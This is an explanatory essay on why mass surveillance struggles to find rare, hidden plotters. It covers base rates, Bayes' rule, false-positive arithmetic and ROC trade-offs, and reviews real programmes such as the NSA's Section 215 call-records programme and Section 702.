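# Limits of Total Surveillance Against Rare, Concealed Threats

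## What mass surveillance is and how its success is judged

Mass surveillance is the collection of data on a whole population, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Governments do it by copying the traffic on international cables, storing telephone records and screening travellers. In targeted surveillance, police or an intelligence agency already suspect a particular person or place and collect data only on that target. Agencies defend mass surveillance largely by arguing that it can find people they had no reason to suspect. Whether it can do so when there are very few such people and they take care to stay hidden depends partly on how the agency handles the data and partly on how success is defined.

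### From data to arrest

To stop someone, an agency has to collect data, select the small part that looks relevant, analyse that part, and act on the result. The European Court of Human Rights (2021) described almost the same sequence in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a challenge to bulk interception by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In the Court's account, an agency first intercepts the communications of a large number of people and holds them for a time. Computers then apply selectors, which may be "strong" (such as an email address) or complex queries that combine several criteria. An analyst examines the selected material, and the agency then uses the product, perhaps in a report to another service. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* describes five steps, from planning to dissemination. The four-step chain omits planning and includes the action taken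 after a report is distributed.

Suppose three friends plan to bomb a railway station. They do nearly all their planning in one kitchen and, in two months, make a single telephone call about it. Without that call, there would be no data on the plot to collect. The agency records the call along with everybody else's, but neither number is on a list and the conversation matches no query, so the system deletes it after a few days. If the query is better, the call reaches an analyst with four hundred others that morning. She may hear a man ask when the party starts and dismiss the call. Or she may understand what he means and write a report, but it goes to the police of the wrong city on a Friday evening, and the bomb goes off on Saturday. The agency fails to stop the plot in every version, although it had the call in all but the first.

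All four steps have to work, so their success rates multiply. If each works nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did, the chain finds about two plots in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). If one step instead works only one time in five, the chain finds about one plot in seven, and still only one in five if the other three are perfect.

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies knew of two of the future hijackers but did not find them in time. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) recounts the official inquiry's findings. In March 2000 the CIA learned that Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom it could tie to al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the State Department or the FBI. In late August 2001 the FBI began looking for his companion, Khalid al-Mihdhar. It assigned the search to one agent, who had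 never handled a counterterrorism lead, and gave him thirty days. The attacks happened before that time was up. Both men had California driving licences in their real names, and al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego telephone book.

### Whom an agency watches, and what it reads

The European Court of Human Rights distinguished bulk from targeted interception mainly by purpose. States mostly use targeted interception to investigate crimes, and bulk interception to gather foreign intelligence and spot new threats. "Reasonable suspicion", a usual condition for tapping one person's telephone, is therefore poorly suited to bulk interception. The French government, which intervened in the case, argued that requiring suspicion would make bulk interception operationally useless, because the authorities generally cannot know in advance whose messages will matter.

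Mass and targeted surveillance overlap in practice, since an agency can collect from everyone and then search for one person. The British government argued that GCHQ had to do this because internet messages travel in small packets over unpredictable routes, so getting even a small proportion of a known foreign target's messages required intercepting everything on a selection of cables. Jonas and Harper's distinction between subject-based and pattern-based analysis is more useful here. Subject-based analysis starts from a known person and traces links outward. Pattern-based analysis searches a large body of data for people whose records fit a statistical profile, without a known suspect to start from. Using bulk data to follow a known suspect is little evidence that an agency can find an unknown one, and the case for watching everybody depends on finding unknown suspects.

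AI companies and the American military have recently argued over what "mass surveillance" means. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to let the department use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic's rival OpenAI did reach a deal with the department. According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026), the contract addresses the "unconstrained" collection of private information, which critics think leaves room for lawful mass surveillance using public information. If mass surveillance is defined by whom the state watches rather than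 how it gets the data, then surveillance using purchased or public records also counts.

Mass surveillance can collect both content and metadata. Content is what people say or write to each other, while metadata show who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long. The French, Dutch and British governments all told the court that content is more sensitive. The judges were less sure, because several pieces of metadata surround every piece of content, and they can expose a person's contacts and movements even when encryption hides the message. GCHQ discarded unselected content at once or within days, but could keep metadata for several months because it relied on metadata to discover "unknown unknowns" by fitting together small items that looked uninteresting individually.

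### Hits, misses and false alarms

The base rate is the share of real targets in the population that the agency searches. If ten people in a group of 1,000 are secretly preparing serious harm, the base rate is 1 per cent, which is high. A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2006) gives about the same rate for future killers among people on probation in Philadelphia, where the city was trying to predict who would commit murder. For terrorists among US residents, it gives a rate of one in millions.

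Now let a search flag 108 of the 1,000, with the following result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent people | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the search flags, here nine out of ten, or 90 per cent. The tenth plotter is a miss. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the search flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10 per cent. Positive predictive value concerns the flagged group alone: it is the share of flagged people who are real targets, here nine out of 108, or one in twelve. So the search is right about 900 of the 1,000 people, and an officer who knocks on the door of someone it has flagged will still meet an innocent person eleven times out of twelve. (A search that flagged nobody would be right about 990 people, which is one reason to distrust the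 word "accurate" when it stands alone.)

A stricter rule might flag five plotters and ten innocent people, which would raise the positive predictive value to one in three but miss half the plotters. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (2005), the security writer Bruce Schneier writes that tuning a system to reduce false alarms makes it miss more targets, and vice versa, and that only a well-defined profile of the target reduces both errors. The base rate matters as much as the rule. With one plotter in a million people, the original search would flag about 100,000 innocent people alongside him.

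These measures can differ widely for the same list. In the days after September 11 Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched American records for people with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats. The list included five of the nineteen hijackers, so its sensitivity was about 26 per cent and its positive predictive value about 0.4 per cent. Jonas and Harper, who report the case, write of "a greater than 99 percent false positive rate", meaning the share of the list that was innocent. By the definition above, and counting about 300 million residents, the false positive rate was nearer 0.0004 per cent. A claim about surveillance may refer to either kind of rate, so it is worth checking which. Asher was also searching after the event, when investigators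 already knew who the attackers were and how they had worked.

### Why plotters are harder to find than stolen cards

Few people take part in concealed plots. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) lists 58 terrorist attacks for 2024, including failed and foiled ones. Defence24's *Europol and the new terrorism algorithm* (2026) gives a figure of 45 for 2025. Police across the EU arrested 449 people for terrorism-related offences in 2024, according to Newswav's *How many terrorist attacks did the EU record in 2024?*, or about one resident in a million. Not everyone arrested was plotting an attack, and some plotters escaped arrest, so this rate indicates only the order of magnitude of the share of residents involved in plots.

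Rare events also give a statistical model little to learn from. Such a model finds new cases by their similarity to old ones, and Jonas and Harper argue that there are too few past cases of terrorism, each planned and carried out differently, to form a pattern. They add that plotters could defeat a search for unusual behaviour by acting as normally as possible, and that such a search might do worse than a random one. This is an example of the third difficulty, which is that targets know somebody is looking and change their behaviour in response.

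Card fraud detection is the usual example of a search through everyone's data that works. Schneier estimates that thieves use about 10 million of the 900 million cards in circulation in the United States each year. Many thieves behave alike, buying luxury goods or things that are easy to resell. When a bank's system flags a purchase, an employee calls the cardholder, who knows whether it was fraud. The call takes a few minutes, and the bank can use the answer to train its model. Investigators may take weeks to check a terrorism lead and still be unsure.

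Fraud is a small share of payments, but the number of cases is large enough to help banks detect it. The EBA (2025), the European Union's banking regulator, reported jointly with the European Central Bank that fraud made up about 0.002 per cent of the value of payments in 2024. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) gives around 9 million fraudulent transactions of all kinds for the euro area. Fraudsters also change their methods. The same regulators found that stronger checks on the payer's identity still work against older kinds of fraud, while schemes that trick people into sending the money themselves are increasing. But a new trick used thousands of times soon shows up in the banks' records, whereas a bomber who changes his method may leave one example, which investigators get after the explosion.

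### Catching some and missing none

Schneier notes that bank fraud systems are valuable even if they miss many thefts, since each theft they stop saves money. Ordinary counterterrorism is similar, because each foiled plot is worth finding even when other attacks go ahead. Of the 58 attacks that Europol lists for 2024, the authorities foiled 19, while 34 went ahead and 5 failed. They foiled 15 of the 24 jihadist attacks in 2025, according to a repost of Europol's text titled *Here is the full report*.

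These ratios do not give the sensitivity of mass surveillance. Police may have foiled a plot through an informant or a worried relative, without using a database. The count of misses is also complete only for plots that end in public, such as bombings. A search that overlooks a hidden laboratory looks just as successful as a search with nothing to find. Secrecy makes sensitivity even harder to estimate. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, by the campaigning group Privacy International, is an attempt to establish how intelligence agencies use AI, and it had to rely on leaked documents, procurement requests and guarded public statements.

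Finding every plot is much harder than finding some. A search can miss none by flagging all 1,000 people in the group, but that leaves the positive predictive value at the base rate of 1 per cent and gives investigators no help. For a search that does narrow the field, the difficulty grows with the number of plots. If it finds each plot with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the rest, the chance that it finds all of ten plots is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. At 99 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent. The first search could satisfy someone who wants to stop most bombings, but neither is good enough for someone who proposes to monitor everyone because even one catastrophic weapon would be too many. The calculation also probably overstates both chances, since it assumes that later plotters learn nothing from earlier ones about what the search can detect.

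## Why searches for rare targets produce mostly false alarms

How far an investigator can trust a list of flagged people depends on both the test and the base rate, and a little algebra shows how they combine.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a population contains T real targets and N innocent people. A search with sensitivity s flags s × T of the targets. If its false positive rate is f, it also flags f × N of the innocent. Dividing one number by the other gives the odds that a flagged person is a real target:

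(s × T) / (f × N) = (T / N) × (s / f)

T / N is the prior odds, the odds that a person is a target before any search. The likelihood ratio, s / f, is how many times more likely the search is to flag a target than an innocent person. By Bayes' rule, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equal the posterior odds, the odds that a flagged person is a target.

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 330 million are secretly plotting an attack. A computer checks everyone's records with a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, which is better than anyone has reason to expect. It flags 990 of the plotters and about 330,000 innocent people. The positive predictive value is therefore about 0.3 per cent, or one plotter for every 334 people flagged. The odds form gives the same answer. Prior odds of 1 to 330,000 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.001 = 990 give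 posterior odds of 1 to 333.

A flagged person has an even chance of being a plotter only if the likelihood ratio is about 330,000, enough to offset prior odds of about 1 to 330,000. Higher sensitivity hardly helps, since catching all 1,000 plotters would add ten names to a list of 331,000. Instead, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to three in a million.

Some tests reach such ratios. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, puts the chance that two unrelated people share a standard DNA profile at about one in a trillion. At that rate, a search of a million people will almost never match the wrong person. But a DNA profile shows who left a sample at a scene, and investigators seldom have a sample to compare while a plot is still being prepared.

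The other way to improve the odds is to search a smaller group in which plotters are more common. If one person in a thousand is a plotter, the same computer search gives even odds that a person it flags is one. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detector tests for the US government, describes a test that catches half of all liars and has a likelihood ratio of a little over 4. Among criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, a person who fails has an 81 per cent chance of being a liar. When an agency uses the same test to screen staff, one in a thousand of whom is a serious security risk, a person who fails has a 0.4 per cent chance of being such a risk.

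### The case that mass surveillance cannot work

In 2006, after reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, was secretly monitoring domestic calls and emails, a psychologist at the University of Tromsø in Norway used Bayes' rule to argue that the programme could not find terrorists. Rudmin (2006), in *The Politics of Paranoia and Intimidation*, assumed 300 million residents and 1,000 terrorists, and tried three levels of performance:

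| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 30,000 | 1.3% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 30,000 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 3,000 | 23% |

He called the programme useless in all three cases, arguing that a positive predictive value of 50 per cent is no better than tossing a coin and that a useful system should come close to 100 per cent. Since no system finds every target without false positives, he concluded that it was "logically impossible" for mass surveillance to be effective against terrorists. He then looked for a target common enough to make the programme worthwhile. If 30 per cent of Americans wanted the president impeached, as a poll that month suggested, a search for them with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent would have a positive predictive value of about 98 per cent. He took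 this as a sign of the NSA's real target.

Six weeks later, Schneier reprinted the calculation with approval in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*. He had made a similar argument in an earlier essay on data mining, counting events instead of people. He assumed a trillion calls, emails, purchases and other events a year, ten of which belonged to real plots, and a system that wrongly flagged one innocent event in a hundred. The police would have to investigate 27 million alarms a day to find less than one plot a month. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent event in a million, they would still have about 2,750 alarms a day.

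The two calculations differ largely because Schneier counts events and Rudmin counts people. If a person makes ten innocent calls and purchases a day, Schneier's system has 3,650 chances a year to flag him wrongly, while Rudmin's system classifies him only once. Real plotters also produce more than one event each, so an analyst who groups events by person has fewer alarms to check and more evidence about each. Schneier's figures describe a badly designed system better than they describe a limit on all systems.

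Rudmin's arithmetic is correct, but his conclusion depends on a standard of usefulness that he never justifies. In the comments under Schneier's post, several readers objected to the comparison with a coin toss. If an agency tossed a coin for each resident and investigated everyone who got heads, one person in 300,000 on its list would be a terrorist, the same as in the population. Rudmin's weakest system raises that share about 4,000 times, by cutting 300 million people to about 30,400 while keeping 400 of the 1,000 terrorists. One reader remarked that if one lead in a hundred was good, the NSA had only to look at a hundred people to find a terrorist, and another called the demand for perfect accuracy a straw man. On a physics mailing list, Jack pointed out in *NASA versus Bayes* that Rudmin never says what "effective" means, so his numbers can't establish anything about effectiveness. The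 inference about the NSA's motives is weaker still. Even if the system would be good at finding the president's opponents, the people who built it may have overrated its ability to find terrorists.

### What a false alarm costs

Whether 30,000 false leads are too many depends on how much time the agency spends on each. One of Schneier's readers, Mike Hamburg, imagined thirty analysts, each reading the computer's evidence on four or five people per working day and discarding the obvious mistakes. They would get through Rudmin's list in a year. At that pace, the 331,000 names in the example above would occupy about 330 analysts for a year, and a large intelligence agency could employ that many. If each name instead needed two weeks of an investigator's time, the same list would occupy more than 14,000 investigators for a year.

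The longer estimate is more accurate for any lead that isn't dismissed on first reading, because no simple test can confirm a flag the way a cardholder can confirm a payment. The Week's *The simple math problem that blows apart the NSA's surveillance justifications* centers on this difficulty.

Checking a flagged person can still be worthwhile when the positive predictive value is low, provided that this value multiplied by the benefit of finding a plotter exceeds the burden of one check. At 0.3 per cent, the benefit has to be more than 334 times the burden. Two weeks on each of 334 people is about fourteen years of one investigator's work, which a government might well accept to stop a large bombing. A reader named Tamas pointed out that doctors use screening tests with low predictive values for the same reason. Another reader observed that if false alarms had no burden, the agency could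 declare everyone in the country a terrorist. The burden must also include what the check does to the 333 innocent people, which varies from an unnoticed look at a file to an armed raid.

Governments seldom publish the numbers needed for this calculation. European Union law requires airlines to send national police units the booking records of passengers on flights into and out of the Union. The units compare these records with databases and secret criteria. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year. An official has to review each match before passing it on, but member states do not have to report how many matches were wrong.

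The same researchers asked 1,550 Finns how many false alarms they would accept. Each respondent read a scenario in which a computer had wrongly flagged between 1 and 30 of 200 passengers, then chose whether to prioritise catching criminals or protecting innocent people's privacy. The researchers estimated from the answers that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers and 22 per 200 ferry passengers. That is a false positive rate of 11 to 13 per cent, more than a hundred times the rate in the 330-million example. The number of real criminals, which ranged from none to four, had no detectable effect on the answers. The figures probably overstate what people would accept in practice, partly because the police in the scenario cleared every innocent passenger. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' unusual trust in the authorities, or a failure to weigh harms to other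 people, may explain the result.

### Testing the flagged people again

Before acting on the first flag, an agency could give everyone on the list of 331,000 a second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's. Bayes' rule then applies again, using the posterior odds from the first test as the new prior odds. Multiplying odds of 1 to 333 by 990 gives about 3 to 1, so the positive predictive value rises from 0.3 to about 75 per cent. The second test flags 980 of the 990 plotters and about 330 of the 330,000 innocent people. A third such test would leave 970 plotters and probably no innocent people.

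This would overturn Rudmin's conclusion if agencies had such tests, but independence is hard to achieve. An aid worker who often telephones a war zone, flies there twice a year and sends money to a family she met there may set off separate tests based on telephone records, travel and bank transfers, all for the same innocent reason. The three tests mostly repeat one observation. The table shows how quickly the benefit of a second test disappears when it tends to flag the people the first one wrongly flagged. The table assumes that the second test still finds 99 per cent of the remaining plotters.

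| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second test also flags | Innocent people still flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 330 | 75% |
| 1% | 3,300 | 23% |
| 10% | 33,000 | 3% |
| 50% | 165,000 | 0.6% |

Different tests can also miss the same people. A plotter who leaves his phone at home and pays in cash may escape every test that relies on phone and bank records. The best second test therefore uses a different kind of evidence, such as what an investigator finds by visiting a garage, but collecting that evidence takes the investigator's time.

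Critics of surveillance have sometimes overestimated how many people it would wrongly flag. In 2003 the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, told Congress that monthly checks on all Americans with 99.9 per cent accuracy could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) replied in *Information Awareness* that this estimate treats each month's errors as largely independent. A system that wrongly flags someone in January will probably flag the same person in February, so the annual total may be up to ten times too high.

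Repeated testing also loses plotters. Hamburg's scheme begins with Rudmin's 30,400 names, 400 of them terrorists. His analysts cut the list to about 3,000 with 100 terrorists, and a closer review cuts it to 300 or 400 with 50. Police would then find a terrorist about once in every seven investigations, a rate most detectives would welcome. But the scheme finds 50 of the original 1,000. (Hamburg said openly that he had made up his numbers.)

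### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

Most searches give each person a score and flag those who score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more targets but also flags more innocent people. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows each threshold as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the sensitivity on the vertical. At the bottom left the system flags nobody, and at the top right it flags everybody. The curve for a test no better than guessing is the diagonal between those corners, and the curve for a better test bends towards the top left. The area under the curve, a common summary of a test's quality, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test.

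The slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner of the ROC curve to any point on it equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold. In the 330-million example, a flagged person has even odds of being a real target only if the slope is 330,000, which is practically vertical. Only the extreme left edge of the curve therefore matters, and the area under the whole curve is a poor measure of performance there.

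The National Research Council calculated the trade-off between catching spies and accusing loyal staff at an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a polygraph with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which it thought better than real screening achieves. With a "suspicious" threshold, low enough to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,606 loyal employees also fail the test, according to CBS News. With a "friendly" threshold, almost nobody fails and the test finds few spies, though it may deter some. Across all the cases the committee calculated, the proportion of spies among those tested affected the number of false alarms per spy caught far more than the threshold or the test's accuracy did.

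How many real targets an agency misses when it raises the threshold depends on how well the test separates them from everyone else. The Council assumed in its calculations that the scores of liars and of truthful people follow two bell curves of equal width. If so, an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 means that the centres of the bell curves are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. For the computer search in the 330-million example, the gap is about 5.4. If its operators raise the threshold until half the flagged people are plotters, it still finds about 800 of the 1,000 and flags about 800 innocent people. The polygraph, with its threshold set by the same rule in the same population, would find about one plotter in a billion. These figures depend on the scores still following bell curves far out in the tails, and no agency has enough known plotters to check that.

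Choosing the threshold therefore requires an estimate of the base rate and a judgment about how many innocent suspects are worth one prevented attack. The National Research Council suggests estimating the base rate by starting with the 139 spies known from 1940 to 1994 and adding a guess for those nobody caught or reported. Jensen and colleagues concede that reasonable people will disagree about how many innocent suspects are acceptable.

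Jensen and his co-authors mainly argue that a better design can improve the whole ROC curve. They had funding from DARPA, the Pentagon research agency whose Total Information Awareness programme had provoked the Association for Computing Machinery's letter. They objected that critics imagined a system that judges each person separately, once, with a yes or a no. In their simulation, people belong to groups of five, such as families or terrorist cells, and 2 per cent of the groups are terrorist. The system first gives each person a fairly unreliable score, with a gap of 1.5 standard deviations between terrorists and others. It then replaces each score with the average for that person and everyone linked to them. Averaging cancels part of the random error, so an innocent person whose score is high by chance moves closer to the low scores of her friends. This improved the ROC curve at every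 threshold, even when half of each person's links led outside the group. Another version looked up links only for the highest-scoring 2 per cent and the people around them. It was still moderately accurate and needed full records for only about a tenth of the population.

The improvement is real, but the simulation's base rate of 2 per cent is about 6,600 times higher than that of 1,000 plotters among 330 million people. Even in the most favourable case, with all five members of a cell linked only to each other, averaging five independent scores would widen the gap from 1.5 to about 3.4 standard deviations. If the threshold were set so that half the people flagged in the larger population were plotters, such a system would find about 3 per cent of the plotters. Jensen and his colleagues also acknowledge that the method gives almost no help against people who act alone. They note that members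 of an innocent group often share whatever trait raised their scores, in which case the system will wrongly flag the whole group, and that plotters can stop contacting each other or add misleading links.

### Counting coincidences

Rudmin and Schneier assume a false positive rate, while Pollanen, a mathematician at Trent University in Canada, calculates one for a hypothetical system. In his example, an agency monitors 1,000 yes-or-no indicators for each person, such as whether their phone was near a crime scene when the crime occurred. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each indicator by coincidence, and so matches five on average. The system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

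Even that threshold would produce about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people, and about 75,000 in a country of 330 million. The probability that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators is 0.005^15, or about 3 × 10^-35, but there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15 indicators from 1,000, and matching any of these sets triggers a flag. Multiplying the two numbers, and then multiplying by the 0.7 per cent chance that none of the other 985 indicators match, gives about 0.00015 for exactly 15 matches. Adding the chances of 16 or more matches brings the total to 0.000226.

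This is a good warning against judging evidence by how unlikely an exact prediction of it would have been. But Pollanen also claims that beyond a certain scale, neither a different threshold nor a better algorithm can prevent failure. That claim rests partly on his definition of an unreliable system as one that is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person. By that standard, almost every large screening programme fails, including useful ones.

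Pollanen also gives a condition based on positive predictive value, which is the more relevant measure. Whether that condition is met depends on how many indicators a real plotter matches, but he states that his analysis does not address the detection of real targets. The next table adds plotters to his model, assuming they match either 10 or 30 indicators on average, with the same kind of random variation as innocent people.

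| Matches needed for a flag | Innocent people flagged, of 330 million | Plotters found of 1,000, if they average 10 matches | Plotters found of 1,000, if they average 30 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 75,000 | 84 | 999 |
| 20 | about 110 | 3 | 978 |
| 25 | probably none | probably none | 843 |

If plotters average 30 matches, a threshold of 20 gives a positive predictive value of about 90 per cent and misses 22 of them. If they average 10, no threshold is useful. Pollanen shows that the positive predictive value approaches 100 per cent as the threshold rises, but dismisses this as mainly theoretical because a very strict system flags hardly anyone. That objection holds if plotters resemble everybody else, though his mathematics does not establish whether real plotters do.

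The model also gives every indicator the same weight. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of innocent people and half of all plotters have bought a certain chemical. The purchase has a likelihood ratio of 100, and three independent indicators of that strength have a combined ratio of a million, which gives posterior odds of 3 to 1 in the 330-million example. An indicator that matches 0.5 per cent of innocent people but only 1 per cent of plotters has a likelihood ratio of 2, yet a simple count treats it the same as the chemical purchase. A system that weighted its indicators would do far better than Pollanen's, but the weights are hard to estimate from so few past plots.

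Pollanen's prediction that growing data will ruin every system has a similar weakness, because he keeps the threshold for flagging people fixed. In his example, a border agency starts with 100 indicators, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false match, and flags people who match five. If the number of indicators grows by half each year, the average innocent traveller matches five after about four years. But even on the first day, the system flags about 3,700 innocent travellers per million. If the threshold rises with the data, false alerts become rarer. In the earlier model, they fall from 226 per million to about one in four million with 2,000 indicators and a threshold of 30.

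That improvement requires the new indicators to add information, and Pollanen's strongest point is that they often do not. People go to the same places every day, and neighbouring places attract the same people. He estimates that a year of daily location records amounts to about six independent observations, and that 10,000 monitored locations in a city amount to about 64. He acknowledges that these are rough approximations, but his test on American census records from 30,162 people also found that traits tend to occur together. He counted how many of 15 ordinary traits each person had, such as being self-employed or working long hours. Six or more traits occurred in 5.9 per cent of people, compared with 3.7 per cent in a model that assumed the traits were independent.

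False alarms also fall unevenly. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. Residents of one are watched more closely, which makes them four times as likely to match any given indicator by chance. With 100 indicators and a threshold of three matches, the system flags about 1,400 people in the less watched neighbourhood and 32,300 in the other. Raising the threshold to six in the more closely watched neighbourhood would make the two numbers roughly equal, but a plotter there would then have to match twice as many indicators as one in the other neighbourhood before the system flagged him.

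## What mass screening programmes have found in practice

Most of the error rates in the last section were assumptions, but official reviews, court rulings and leaked slides contain enough figures to trace several real programmes from the people screened to the cases confirmed. It also matters whether each search found people the authorities did not already suspect, since the case for watching everybody depends on finding them.

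### American telephone records

In October 2001 President George W. Bush allowed the NSA to collect Americans' call and email records in bulk, and to intercept some of their international communications, without a court's approval. The programme, codenamed Stellar Wind, sent tips to the FBI. In 2004 the FBI checked a sample to see how many had made a "significant contribution", meaning they helped identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or develop an informant. According to Techdirt's *NSA's Stellar Wind Program Was Almost Completely Useless*, 1.2 per cent of the tips from 2001 to 2004 had done so. The FBI later reviewed all the leads that the warrantless wiretapping produced between August 2004 and January 2006 and found none useful. Gant News, which dates the sampled tips from 2001 to 2005, adds that FBI officials still called the programme useful.

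A yield of one tip in 83 may be worthwhile if the tips are quick to check. But the FBI defined success broadly, counting a tip that produced an informant the same as one that exposed a terrorist. Inspectors general from several agencies reviewed the programme in 2009. Consortium News reported that most of the intelligence officials they interviewed had difficulty naming a case in which it had directly contributed to a counterterrorism success.

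In May 2006 a secret court began approving the collection of call records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed after September 11. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency whose members could read classified files, published the fullest account of the results in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The report describes a system in which telephone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records held only metadata, and the NSA kept them for five years.

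Analysts could search the NSA's database of phone records only by starting from a "seed", a number for which one of 22 officials had found reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism. They could then see every number within three "hops" of the seed, meaning its contacts, their contacts, and those contacts' contacts. If each number has 75 contacts, three hops reach about 420,000 numbers. So although the NSA collected records on almost everybody, it could find new suspects only within three hops of a number it already suspected.

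Storing all call records had advantages. If a suspect calls a man unknown to the agency, and that man also calls somebody the agency is already watching, an analyst with the whole database would see the link at once. An investigator who requested only the suspect's records might see no reason to look further. The Board accepted this, along with the benefits of faster searches and access to older records, and looked for cases in which these advantages had made a difference.

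In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme. The intelligence agencies then compiled a list of 54 cases to which Section 215 or a second programme, Section 702, had contributed. Only twelve involved Section 215. The Board sorted those twelve by how the call records had contributed, counting some cases more than once.

| What the call records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about a known suspect or plot | 7 |
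| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Gave the FBI leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

In nearly all the cases where the programme added detail, the FBI had obtained the same information by itself. Two of the Board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme. One of them, Elisebeth Collins Cook, argued that the majority defined success too narrowly, because a tool that helps investigators decide where to look is valuable even if it never uncovers a plot. Her point is fair for the five cases in which the records ruled out an American connection, since the FBI could then send its agents elsewhere. The majority acknowledged that benefit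 but doubted that it justified storing a whole country's call records.

The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a Somali immigrant in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a number in Somalia that it associated with the armed group al-Shabaab, and found that a San Diego number had been in indirect contact with it. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin and reopened an investigation of him it had closed several years earlier for lack of information. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men of sending a total of $10,900 to al-Shabaab. None of them had planned an attack. Moalin's number had also come up in other FBI investigations, so the Board thought that agents might well have found him anyway.

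Sean Joyce, then the FBI's deputy director, told Congress that the NSA's tip enabled the Bureau to identify Moalin's associates and cut off their support for al-Shabaab. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that the bulk collection had broken the surveillance statute. After reading the classified file, however, the judges upheld the convictions because the government had not needed the call records to justify its wiretap of Moalin's phone. They wrote that if officials had given the public a contrary impression, it was inconsistent with the classified record.

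Congress replaced the NSA's bulk phone records programme in 2015. Phone companies now kept the records and gave the NSA only those within two hops of an approved number. By the intelligence agencies' count, 40 targets still led to about 534 million records in 2017. In 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the new version had led to only 15 intelligence reports and had given the FBI unique information just twice. The Board attributed part of this low yield to changes in technology since the programme began. The NSA had stopped using the new version before the Board reported.

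### Strangers who wrote to known suspects

Officials defending the call-records programme most often cited the September 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him, urgently asking for the right mixture of ingredients for explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, watched his home around the clock, and followed him when he drove to New York. Zazi gave up the plan after an imam whom agents had questioned about him warned him by telephone. The call records contributed only a telephone number for an accomplice whom the FBI already knew about and arrested months later.

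In this case the NSA found someone it had not known about, days before he meant to attack, by reading one known man's email. Another investigation that year also began with a known target, an extremist in Yemen. While monitoring him online, the NSA noticed his contact with an unknown person in Kansas City. The FBI identified this person as Khalid Ouazzani and through him found people in the very early stages of planning to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. The NSA then searched the call records for their numbers but, according to the Board, found only connections that the FBI had discovered independently.

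Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA chooses particular foreigners abroad and obtains their messages with the help of American companies. It had about 89,000 targets in 2013, so this is targeted surveillance on a very large scale, although it also captures what Americans write to the targets. The same Board reviewed the programme in a second report in 2014 and judged it much more favourably. In about thirty of the cases it examined, Section 702 collection first led the authorities to unknown terrorists or plots, and in about twenty it supported an existing investigation. Most of the cases concerned other countries. Outsiders cannot check them because the details are secret, but the Board had just dismissed the call-records programme after similar access to secret files, which makes its praise for Section 702 more credible.

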